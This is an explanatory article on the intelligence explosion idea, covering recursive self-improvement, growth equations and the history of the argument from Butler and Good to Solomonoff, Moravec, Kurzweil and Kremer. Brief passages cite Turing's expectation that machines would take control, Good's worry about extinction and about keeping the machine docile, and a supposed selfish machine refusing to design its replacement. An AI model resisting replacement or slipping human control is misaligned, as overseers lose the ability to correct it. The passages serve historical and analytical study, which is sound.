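# The intelligence explosion: the idea that AI could improve itself at the speed of computers

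## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI systems doing the work of improving AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of the neural networks behind current AI, and senior researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. They consider an explosion a serious but highly uncertain possibility, and contrast it with the last few years, when progress was fast but largely steady.

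AI research consists largely of digital work such as writing code, running experiments and reading the results. A system that can do this work adds to the labour available for building its successor, and if the successor does the work better or more cheaply, the supply of labour grows again. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) applies the term whether humans still do almost all of the research or none of it, and whether the loop explodes, only raises the pace of progress by some multiple, or soon fizzles out. The word "self" can mislead because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres together, without any single program rewriting its own code.

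"Intelligence explosion" has no settled definition. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for the case where AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as AI developing better AI, faster each time, resulting in exponential growth. The two definitions differ mathematically, because exponential growth does not reach infinity in finite time. The inputs to AI have also grown exponentially for a decade without an explosion.

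### Three claims

The case for an intelligence explosion contains three claims, which writers often treat as one: that AI can improve AI, that the improvement accelerates, and that AI improves a great deal before the process stops.

There is little doubt that AI can improve AI. Most technologies contribute to their own development to some degree (engineers design new computer chips with tools that run on the old ones), and AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. It is not yet known how much of the research they can take over.

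Acceleration is a stronger claim. Under the test that Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, AI systems must be enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power for training. Even full automation of research does not guarantee this. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of some necessary input. Better AI supplies more research labour, but each further advance tends to need more research than the last. Economists summarise the balance between these two effects in a quantity called the returns to research effort.

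An acceleration can be real but brief, so how far it goes is a separate question. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, warns that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration. Chan and colleagues accept that AI will meet computational and physical limits, so the returns to research effort must eventually fall too low to sustain an acceleration. They say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then. Steady progress can also take AI far if it lasts long enough. Acceleration mainly changes how soon AI gets there, and therefore how much time governments and everyone else have to respond.

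### Genes, culture and software

The expectation that AI could improve unusually fast is based on comparing it with the two processes that produced human abilities. One is genetic evolution, in which a useful mutation spreads only as its carriers leave more offspring than others do. This usually takes many generations, and a human generation lasts about 25 to 30 years.

Culture is quicker, because people can pick up an invention without waiting for a new generation. But each person spends much of two decades learning what earlier people already knew, and the universities, firms and laboratories that organise new knowledge change over decades. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. They estimate that an automated research workforce could grow by the same factor in months or years through efficiency gains at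 their current rate.

Developers change AI software in cycles of writing code, training and testing. An engineer can alter the code around a finished model in minutes, but training a new frontier model can take three months or more. The developer can then use the new model for research almost immediately, on existing machines. Hardware takes longer to improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The phrase "the speed of computers" can therefore mislead, because a chip performs an operation in about a billionth of a second, while a full round of improvement to a leading AI system still takes months.

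Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, carry the comparison further. They match three kinds of self-improvement in AI to three kinds of human evolution:

- The genetic kind works on the design itself, meaning code, model architecture and chips.
- The cultural kind works through reusable products of thought, such as proofs, software tools and training data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go this way, by learning from games it played against itself while its design stayed fixed.
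- The cooperative kind works through specialisation. Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food, whatever books he owned.

Human genes change so slowly that most recent gains in human ability came from culture and cooperation. AI developers can make the equivalent of genetic changes immediately, and Genewein and colleagues think such changes could matter much more for AI than they have for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared. They are less sure about cooperation. Groups of AI agents today gain mostly from working in parallel, and their specialisation is often superficial.

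### What makes digital minds different

A digital mind is a program, and its makers have a complete description of it. This makes it different from biological minds in several ways, and most of these differences grow with more computing power.

Running the same program on a faster machine increases its serial speed, but nobody can speed up a brain this way. Adding more workers does not have the same effect. When every step of a proof depends on the one before, a thousand extra mathematicians cannot do much to speed it up, but a mathematician who thinks ten times faster can finish it in a tenth of the time.

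A copy of an AI system includes what the original has learned, so it does not have to be trained again. Chan and colleagues use this to estimate the size of an automated workforce. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of research tasks, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues say this could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as present ones. It also does not imply a 10,000-fold gain in output, because 20 million near-identical researchers would duplicate much of each other's work.

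Identical copies of an AI model can learn from each other's experience by pooling the numerical adjustments that training makes to each copy. People have to put what they know into speech or writing, which others must then interpret. Shared learning between copies still has a limit, because a record of another agent's actions does not always contain enough information to learn good decisions from.

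Researchers, human or artificial, can directly edit a model's code, train the result and compare it with the old version. But access to the design doesn't mean they understand it, because most of what a modern model can do lies in billions of numbers that no one wrote by hand. In practice, researchers mostly change how a model is trained, and then have to train one to find out what the change did.

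Biological brains may keep some advantages. They use analogue computation, which could in principle take less energy than digital computation. Genewein and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that humans have to form compact, abstract models of the world because they can communicate so little at a time, and that machines without this constraint may never need to. Training on human text seems to give AI systems many of those abstractions anyway, but it is unclear whether it also enables them to form new ones.

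### Chips, spending and algorithms

Three inputs account for most of the measured growth behind AI progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Investment in AI hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade. The third input is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as better methods reach the same performance with less computing. For example, the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system that set a record in 2012, has since fallen by a factor of about three each year.

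Effective compute combines all three by multiplying physical computing power by algorithmic efficiency. The assumption is that tripling a method's efficiency is as useful as tripling the number of chips. The yearly factors multiply to 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold a year. If that rate held for ten years, effective compute would grow 10-billion-fold.

These rates are uncertain, especially the one for algorithms. One estimate for recent models is six times a year, which would double the total. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Epoch AI agrees about chips, finding that performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. But it also finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing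 2.5 times a year, including the gains from better chips. Combined with a threefold gain from algorithms, that would make effective compute grow about 7.5 times a year. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown faster than the total supply, at five times a year since 2020, with costs rising 3.5 times a year.

It is not known how much ability a given increase in effective compute adds. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, ability could also grow tenfold a year, or it could rise by one equal step a year if each step needs ten times as much compute as the last. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without the step-by-step reasoning introduced then. But a point on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of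 ability outside it, so the straight line does not show which possibility is correct.

In an intelligence explosion, the rate of growth itself rises. Tenfold growth every year is extremely fast, but it doesn't qualify because the rate stays the same. Much of that growth also depends on companies spending more and more money. Chan and colleagues focus on the case where the rate rises through software alone, with the stock of chips held roughly constant, since factories and data centres cannot expand in a few weeks.

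### The growth curves

A single equation shows the difference between growth that slows, growth at a steady rate and growth that accelerates:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of AI, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent p is how strongly the present level feeds back into further progress. If A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, all the curves start at the same height with the same slope and differ only in p.

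With p = 1/2, doubling A raises the speed of progress by only about 41 percent, and the solution is A = (1 + t/2)^2, where t is the time in years. The percentage growth rate falls as A rises. With p = 1, the speed of progress is proportional to A, so growth is exponential, A = e^t, and A doubles about every eight months.

With p = 2, doubling A makes progress four times as fast. Each small gain dA takes time dA/A^2, and adding up these times from the starting level to A gives t = 1 − 1/A, so A = 1/(1 − t). The first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third about six weeks, and A passes every finite level before the year ends.

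| Time in years | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |

Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising. Whenever p is above 1, this equation produces a kind called hyperbolic growth, and the date at which it diverges is a singularity in the mathematical sense. After three months the three curves are within about 5 percent of one another, which is less than the error in most measurements of AI progress. An exponent above 1 does not always produce a quick explosion. With p = 1.1, the curve diverges only after ten years, and at 0.9 years it is at 2.57, barely above the exponential.

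It is also hard to say what A should measure. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so many models use the computing efficiency of AI. Ord notes that these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leave out any gain in each system's intelligence.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to become infinite. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, hardware can only run so fast, and each round of improvement takes some time (its generation time), which the smooth equation ignores. Growth in finite systems usually bends into an S-shape and levels off. The equation therefore describes at most a period before growth reaches some limit, and the outcome depends heavily on where that limit is. If growth followed the p = 2 curve up to a limit of 3, it would stop after eight months, with AI three times as advanced by whatever measure A represents. If the limit were 1,000,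 growth would reach it about nine hours before the end of the year.

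## The first statements of the argument, 1863–1965

Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, and within a year the American botanist Asa Gray was explaining evolution by comparing it to the way people improve boats. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, quotes his account, in which people alter their boats a little at a time, keep the best ones for each use and let the rest wear out, until one primitive craft has given rise to the skiff and the sloop. Samuel Butler reversed the comparison and asked what evolution implied for machines.

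### Samuel Butler's machines

Samuel Butler was a Cambridge graduate farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a Christchurch newspaper. It traces machines from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, the largest ship of the day. Butler wrote that machines had advanced by "gigantic strides" while animals and plants progressed slowly. He thought human use shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things, because people keep and develop the machines that serve them. He concluded that humans were creating their own successors and would one day be to machines what dogs and horses are to people, so he urged that every machine be destroyed immediately.

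The one large obstacle Butler saw was that machines depended on people to reproduce. He returned to it in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he now suggested that a complicated machine is more like a city or a society than a single animal, so it does not need to copy itself whole. Most machines were already made by other machines, he wrote, and people put enormous effort into improving the process because they thought it was in their interest. He saw no limit to how far such improvements could accumulate over the generations. This comes close to recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, where people, tools and factories are all part of the loop.

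It is hard to tell how literally Butler meant this. In a preface to *Erewhon*, he denied that the machine chapters were an attempt to make Darwin's theory look absurd. But in another letter, from 1865, he had taken a much friendlier view of machines, describing them as extra limbs of the human body. He also gives no reason for progress to accelerate. His machines improve quickly because people work hard at improving them, and he does not argue that a better steam engine makes the next improvement come sooner.

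### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing, the mathematician and wartime codebreaker, added intelligence to the comparison. In a 1948 report, which Langdon summarises in a bibliography of evolutionary computing, he distinguished "intellectual, genetical and cultural searches". He developed the genetic comparison in a 1950 article on whether machines could think.

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing estimated that he wrote about a thousand binary digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people who never had to discard any work would produce roughly a billion digits in fifty years, which might be enough to imitate an adult mind. He proposed a quicker method, which was to write a program with the mind of a child and then educate it. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would have to try one, see how well it learned, and try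 another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as the hereditary material, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection.

Turing hoped this would be faster than evolution. Survival of the fittest measures advantages slowly, whereas an experimenter can test for them directly. The experimenter also doesn't have to wait for random mutations, because someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Turing had little evidence for this. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

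This argument compares speeds but has no feedback loop. The experimenter is always human, so the search does not get faster as the machines improve. Turing came closer to the idea of an explosion elsewhere in the same article, where he compared minds to atomic piles (early nuclear reactors). A disturbance dies away in a pile below critical size, but above that size it can grow until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea put into them produces on average less than one idea in reply, and that a few are super-critical and turn one idea into a whole theory.

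If each idea leads to 0.9 further ideas on average, one idea eventually produces 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 ideas, including itself, and the process stops. If each leads to 1.1, the number keeps growing, which is the super-critical case in Turing's analogy. Turing asked whether a machine could be super-critical but did not claim to have shown that it could. He called the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

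In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said he expected machines to outstrip people soon after they began to think, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and cited Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. He did not mention machines redesigning themselves.

### Von Neumann's "singularity"

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, who helped found game theory and modern computing and died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about how technology was advancing ever faster and changing human life. History appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

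The remark is about technology in general, though later writers often treat it as an early prediction of superhuman AI. Ulam reports it in one sentence, in his own words, and mentions neither intelligent machines nor any mechanism. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who did much to popularise the term "singularity", acknowledged in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress. The remark also uses the mathematical term loosely. An essential singularity is a point near which a function takes almost every possible value, while a hyperbolic growth curve rises to infinity.

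### Good's argument

I. J. Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war and on computers in Manchester after it. By the end of 1958 he was using the word "explosion". In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

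The best-known version came seven years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, compressed it into a few lines, which amount to this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
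4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. Conclusion: the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The proviso matters because it makes human control depend on advice from the machine itself. Good still favoured building one. James Barrat points out, in a book extract published by Gizmodo, that people who quote the passage almost always leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Good later changed his mind. According to his assistant, he wrote in 1998 that he suspected an ultraintelligent machine would lead to human extinction.

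### Why Good expected it soon

In his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good used evolution to explain his optimism. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. Good inferred that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Building the equivalent of a human baby would then cost many times more, but going on to the equivalent of the baby Newton would add only a small percentage. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

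The 1965 paper used a similar argument against the physicist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

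Good estimated that the human cortex has about five billion nerve cells (modern counts give about 16 billion). These cells work in parallel to an extent that no computer of the 1960s could match, but he expected electronic parts to be perhaps a million times faster. He also argued that people can direct artificial selection intelligently, while evolution is, as he put it in the IBM lecture, "extremely wasteful and blind". He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters linking its parts, and to learn through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. He thought it would need to use ordinary language very well, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor.

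Good valued the machine by comparing it with the economist John Maynard Keynes, who by one estimate had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He called this sum a keynes and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million of them, a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative, since the machine might also make humanity redundant.

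Simulating every neuron in a brain at ten dollars each would cost about $100 billion. Good doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a keynes, which was £100 million, or about $280 million at the time. The likely budget was therefore more than 300 times too small. He hoped that by about 1980 people and computers working together would produce work impressive enough to attract larger grants. On his figures, success would be worth a billion times the likely budget, so even a tiny chance of it would justify the spending. But this holds only if the value is positive, and Good had no way of estimating the chance that it was not.

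### How the forecasts fared

Good's predicted dates were wrong. In the IBM lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant between about 1972 and 1988. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, but none was built by its end. Part of the error was in his hardware forecast. He was sure that large computers would reach a billion pulses per second by about 1980, but commercial processors first ran at that speed in 2000.

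Good's description of the machine has proved more accurate than his dates. Today's leading AI systems are large artificial neural networks that run on highly parallel chips, handle ordinary language and learn partly by reinforcement, though none uses radio, which was also part of his description. The missed dates are weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because Good's claim was about what would follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed, and that has not yet been tested.

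### The gap in the inference

Good's premises allow the process to repeat. Any machine better than an ultraintelligent one is ultraintelligent, so it too could design a better machine, as long as better designs exist. The premises don't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes.

Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine has an ability of 1, on some agreed scale, and takes a year to design its successor. Each machine then designs the next. In all four cases below, every machine is better than the one before:

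| What happens in each round | Ability after ten rounds | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| The first gain is 0.5 and each later gain is half the last; every round takes a year | just under 2 | 10 years |
| Ability rises by 50%; each round takes a third longer than the last | 58 | 50 years |
| Ability rises by 50%; every round takes a year | 58 | 10 years |
| Ability rises by 50%; each round takes a third less time than the last | 58 | 2.9 years |

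Only the last case is an explosion, because its rounds never take more than three years in total, however many there are. This happens if each machine works 1.5 times as fast as the one before and the next design is no harder. If each design instead takes twice as much work as the last, the same gain in speed leads to the second case, in which progress keeps slowing down. Constant gains in a constant time give ordinary exponential growth, and if the gains shrink, ability may never pass 2.

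Good had some grounds for expecting quick steps. In the IBM lecture, he suggested that a mechanical brain might be of little use until it was near a "critical size", so the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many would be short. This resembles Turing's atomic pile, but Good does not say what has to multiply, or by how much, for the machine to be critical. According to the lizard argument, the last steps up to human genius were small ones for evolution. That does not establish that the steps beyond genius are also small, and evolution provides no example of them.

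Good also wrote in 1962 that progress might stop, because a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, just as a business or a country can be too large. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no such limit, but gave no calculation. An editor of the volume added a note objecting that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. This is an early form of the argument from diminishing returns.

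A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement. Good proposed letting it improve itself instead, by adding equipment until it had changed beyond recognition. That would give the machine a reason to continue, but would not affect how fast the improvements came.

Good never wrote down a growth equation, so we can't tell which row of the table applies to his argument. Ray Solomonoff, another AI pioneer, published one in 1985. Starting in 2010, philosophers tried to repair the inference by adding an explicit premise about the size of each step.

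## Singularity models and the long record of growth, 1983–2003

Good argued that machines would design better machines, but never said how quickly. Over the next four decades other writers estimated the speed, at first by analogy and then with equations. Meanwhile economists found that growth in world population and output had accelerated over thousands of years, through a feedback loop similar to the one expected in AI.

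### Vinge's analogy

The encyclopedia entry *Technological singularity* traces the popularity of the term to a 1983 article by Vernor Vinge. Vinge explained the reasoning behind it ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He argued that animals can adapt to problems and even invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, because "the world acts as its own simulator". People can simulate "what if?" in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought computers running such simulations at much higher speeds would leave us as far from our past as we are from other animals.

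Vinge's analogy is right that testing an idea in the mind can be faster than testing it in the world. Someone who can foresee that a bridge would collapse does not have to build it to find out. But this works only if the person's mental model is accurate, and people learned how bridges behave by building them. Vinge assumes that progress is limited mainly by slow thinking, rather than by slow experiments or missing data. He gives no calculation to support "thousands of times".

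The two steps in the analogy also differ in kind, because the argument about computers is mostly about speed, and people did not overtake other animals by thinking an animal's thoughts faster. Vinge saw this difficulty and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He called a fast but otherwise human-level mind "weakly superhuman", and thought the more profound changes would come from minds that were better in other ways too.

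Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this on the steady improvement of hardware, though experts disagreed widely about how much hardware a mind needs. At a 1992 workshop, some participants estimated that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power, while others suspected a gap of up to ten billion. Vinge also described a future in which nothing would ever "wake up" and hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Computing power per dollar has instead kept rising.

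### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff had already put the feedback loop into equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, lists seven milestones, the first of which had already passed:

- A: the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, which began modern AI research.
- B: a general theory of problem solving.
- C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself.
- D: a machine that can read almost any English text and absorb its contents.
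- E: a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for.
- F: machines with about the capacity of the whole computer science community.
- G: machines with many times that capacity.

Solomonoff thought B was the main bottleneck and might take from one to 50 years. C and D could follow within five or ten years, E a few years later, and F about ten years after that. The order turned out differently, because AI systems learned to read English without anyone first finding a general theory of problem solving.

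The step from F to G contains the explosion. Ord gives a simplified version of it, in which computing speed doubles in two years and the researchers are themselves computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Computing speed therefore passes every finite level before the four years are over.

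Solomonoff's own model is a little more complicated because it includes money and human researchers. Let c be the size of the research community, counting humans and machines together, with the human community equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the amount spent on machine researchers each year. The model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

According to the first, spending adds researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. According to the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set a at 0.173, which makes the cost of computing halve every four years when only humans do the research. Dividing one equation by the other and adding up the changes from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives

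dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the squared term dominates, and growth follows the hyperbolic curve with p = 2. Solomonoff called the date when this curve diverges the "infinity point".

If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and Solomonoff put the infinity point 4.6 years away. With a tenth of that spending, it is 11.1 years away, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because human researchers keep making computing cheaper in the meantime.

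Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion then, but only $100 million forty years later. At that point, spending $10 million a year would lead to the infinity point in about 11 years. He thought a hundredfold increase in research capacity was very likely by then, though he did not expect it to become infinite. He compared the effect to a century of advances, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and computers, in one year.

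The result assumes that spending stays constant, which is conservative because a promising technology usually attracts more money. It also assumes that machine researchers add to each other's work without duplicating it. In an afterthought, Solomonoff went further and argued that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could communicate better than separate people do. Finally, the result assumes that new hardware comes into use immediately. In the simplified version, the eleventh doubling takes 17 hours, far too short a time to design, manufacture and install a chip.

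The most important assumption is that each doubling needs the same amount of research as the last. If each needed 1.5 times as much as the one before, the simplified total would rise from four years to eight. If each needed twice as much, every doubling would take two years and the acceleration would disappear. Chip research has required more and more people to keep up its pace. Solomonoff recognised the weakness. Past progress had depended on radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits, and he wrote that for those not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

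### Moravec's threshold

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) asked how much these assumptions could be weakened before the singularity disappeared. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = e^W, where V is computing power and W is the world's knowledge. With a fixed number of human researchers, knowledge then grows at a constant rate and computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If computers do the research instead, both become infinite at a finite date.

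Moravec considered this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, so he tried weaker relations. If computing power is only proportional to knowledge, V = W, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, V = W², the singularity returns, although Moravec had expected such a mild relation to avoid one. Computing power could follow the squared relation if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge.

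Four years later, Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) showed that the singularity returns if the growth exponent is even slightly above 1.

The same threshold appears when progress comes in generations. Suppose each generation of computers designs the next, every design needs the same amount of work, and the first takes a year. The total time then depends on how much faster each generation is than the first:

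| Speed of the nth generation, relative to the first | Years for 10 designs | Years for 1,000 designs | Years for any number of designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| n times | 2.9 | 7.5 | no limit |
| n² times | 1.55 | 1.64 | under 1.65 |
| 2^(n−1) times | just under 2 | just under 2 | under 2 |

Speed therefore does not have to double with every generation. If the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth is 10,000 times as fast, and so on, infinitely many generations take a total of 20 months. If they are only 10 and 100 times as fast, the total time grows without limit, although it takes more than 12,000 generations to pass ten years. For the total to stay finite, the speed of the nth generation must grow slightly faster than n, and even n log n is too slow, as Ord notes in his account of Moravec's result.

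### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that any evolutionary process speeds up because it uses the methods it has already produced to create the next ones. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, and early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands. Each technology eventually exhausts its potential, but another replaces it. Kurzweil counted integrated circuits as the fifth such technology in computing, after mechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors.

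Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade. At that pace, the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate in the year 2000. The total is 20,460 years if each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, and about 14,800 if the rate rises continuously.

Despite his association with the word, Kurzweil did not expect a mathematical singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He preferred double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. One equation that produces it is

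dA/dt = kA log A

A is the amount of knowledge. If k is 1 per year and A starts at 3, A reaches about 20 after one year, 3,400 after two and 3.8 billion after three, but it is still finite at every later date. Kurzweil justified the logarithm as a network effect, in which each member's benefit grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size. Moravec's 2003 note shows that squaring the logarithmic factor is enough to bring the singularity back.

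The appendix also derives double-exponential growth by assuming that the resources devoted to computing grow exponentially. This is a weaker basis for an intelligence explosion, because the acceleration comes from rising investment and stops if investment levels off.

Kurzweil's evidence came from 49 famous calculators and computers, from the machines used for the 1890 US census to personal computers. He found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Later data do not continue this pattern. Epoch AI reports growth of 1.49 times a year for AI chips since 2023, a doubling time of about 21 months, which is much longer than the one year Kurzweil found for 2001.

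Critics have also questioned his choice of data. A list of famous machines is not a representative sample of the computers people could buy. Another of his charts plots major events in evolution and technology against the time until the next one. The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked many of the early events arbitrarily. Kurzweil's book also includes a chart compiled from 15 lists by other people, but independent lists can share a bias, since people know more about recent events and divide them more finely. The writer Kevin Kelly pointed out that the chart measures time backwards from the present, so its line leads to "now" no matter when someone draws it. In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil agreed that nobody could validly extend such a chart into the future.

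### A million years of population growth

Economic history offers a longer test of whether growth can feed on itself. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, modelled the loop between people and ideas:

1. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to population.
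2. For most of history, better technology led to more people instead of richer people, because population grew until income fell back to subsistence.
3. Conclusion: the percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population itself.

This is again hyperbolic growth with p = 2. It does not depend on people becoming cleverer, only on there being more of them. Kremer compared the prediction with estimates going back to one million BC, some of which are below:

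| Year | World population | Growth per year in the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% |
| 1750 | 720 million | 0.45% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% |

Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. The two rose roughly in proportion, whereas exponential growth would have left the rate unchanged. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with each other, such as those of Eurasia, the Americas and Australia before the age of exploration. Technology and population grew faster in the societies that started with more people. This supports the mechanism more directly than a fitted curve does, although there are few such societies and they differed in many ways besides population.

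Growth can also accelerate despite some diminishing returns. Kremer calculated that if each invention added a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the population growth rate would still rise with roughly the two-thirds power of population. That lowers p from 2 to about 1.67, so growth is still hyperbolic.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve and projected, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. But the loop ended because people in richer countries chose to have fewer children. Population growth peaked in 1968 and had halved by 2020, and the population in the mid-2020s was a little over eight billion.

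### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson looked at the same history and saw a few abrupt changes of speed instead of a smooth acceleration. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, fitted total world output since two million BC with three periods of exponential growth:

| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest contributor |
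|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | start of the data |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

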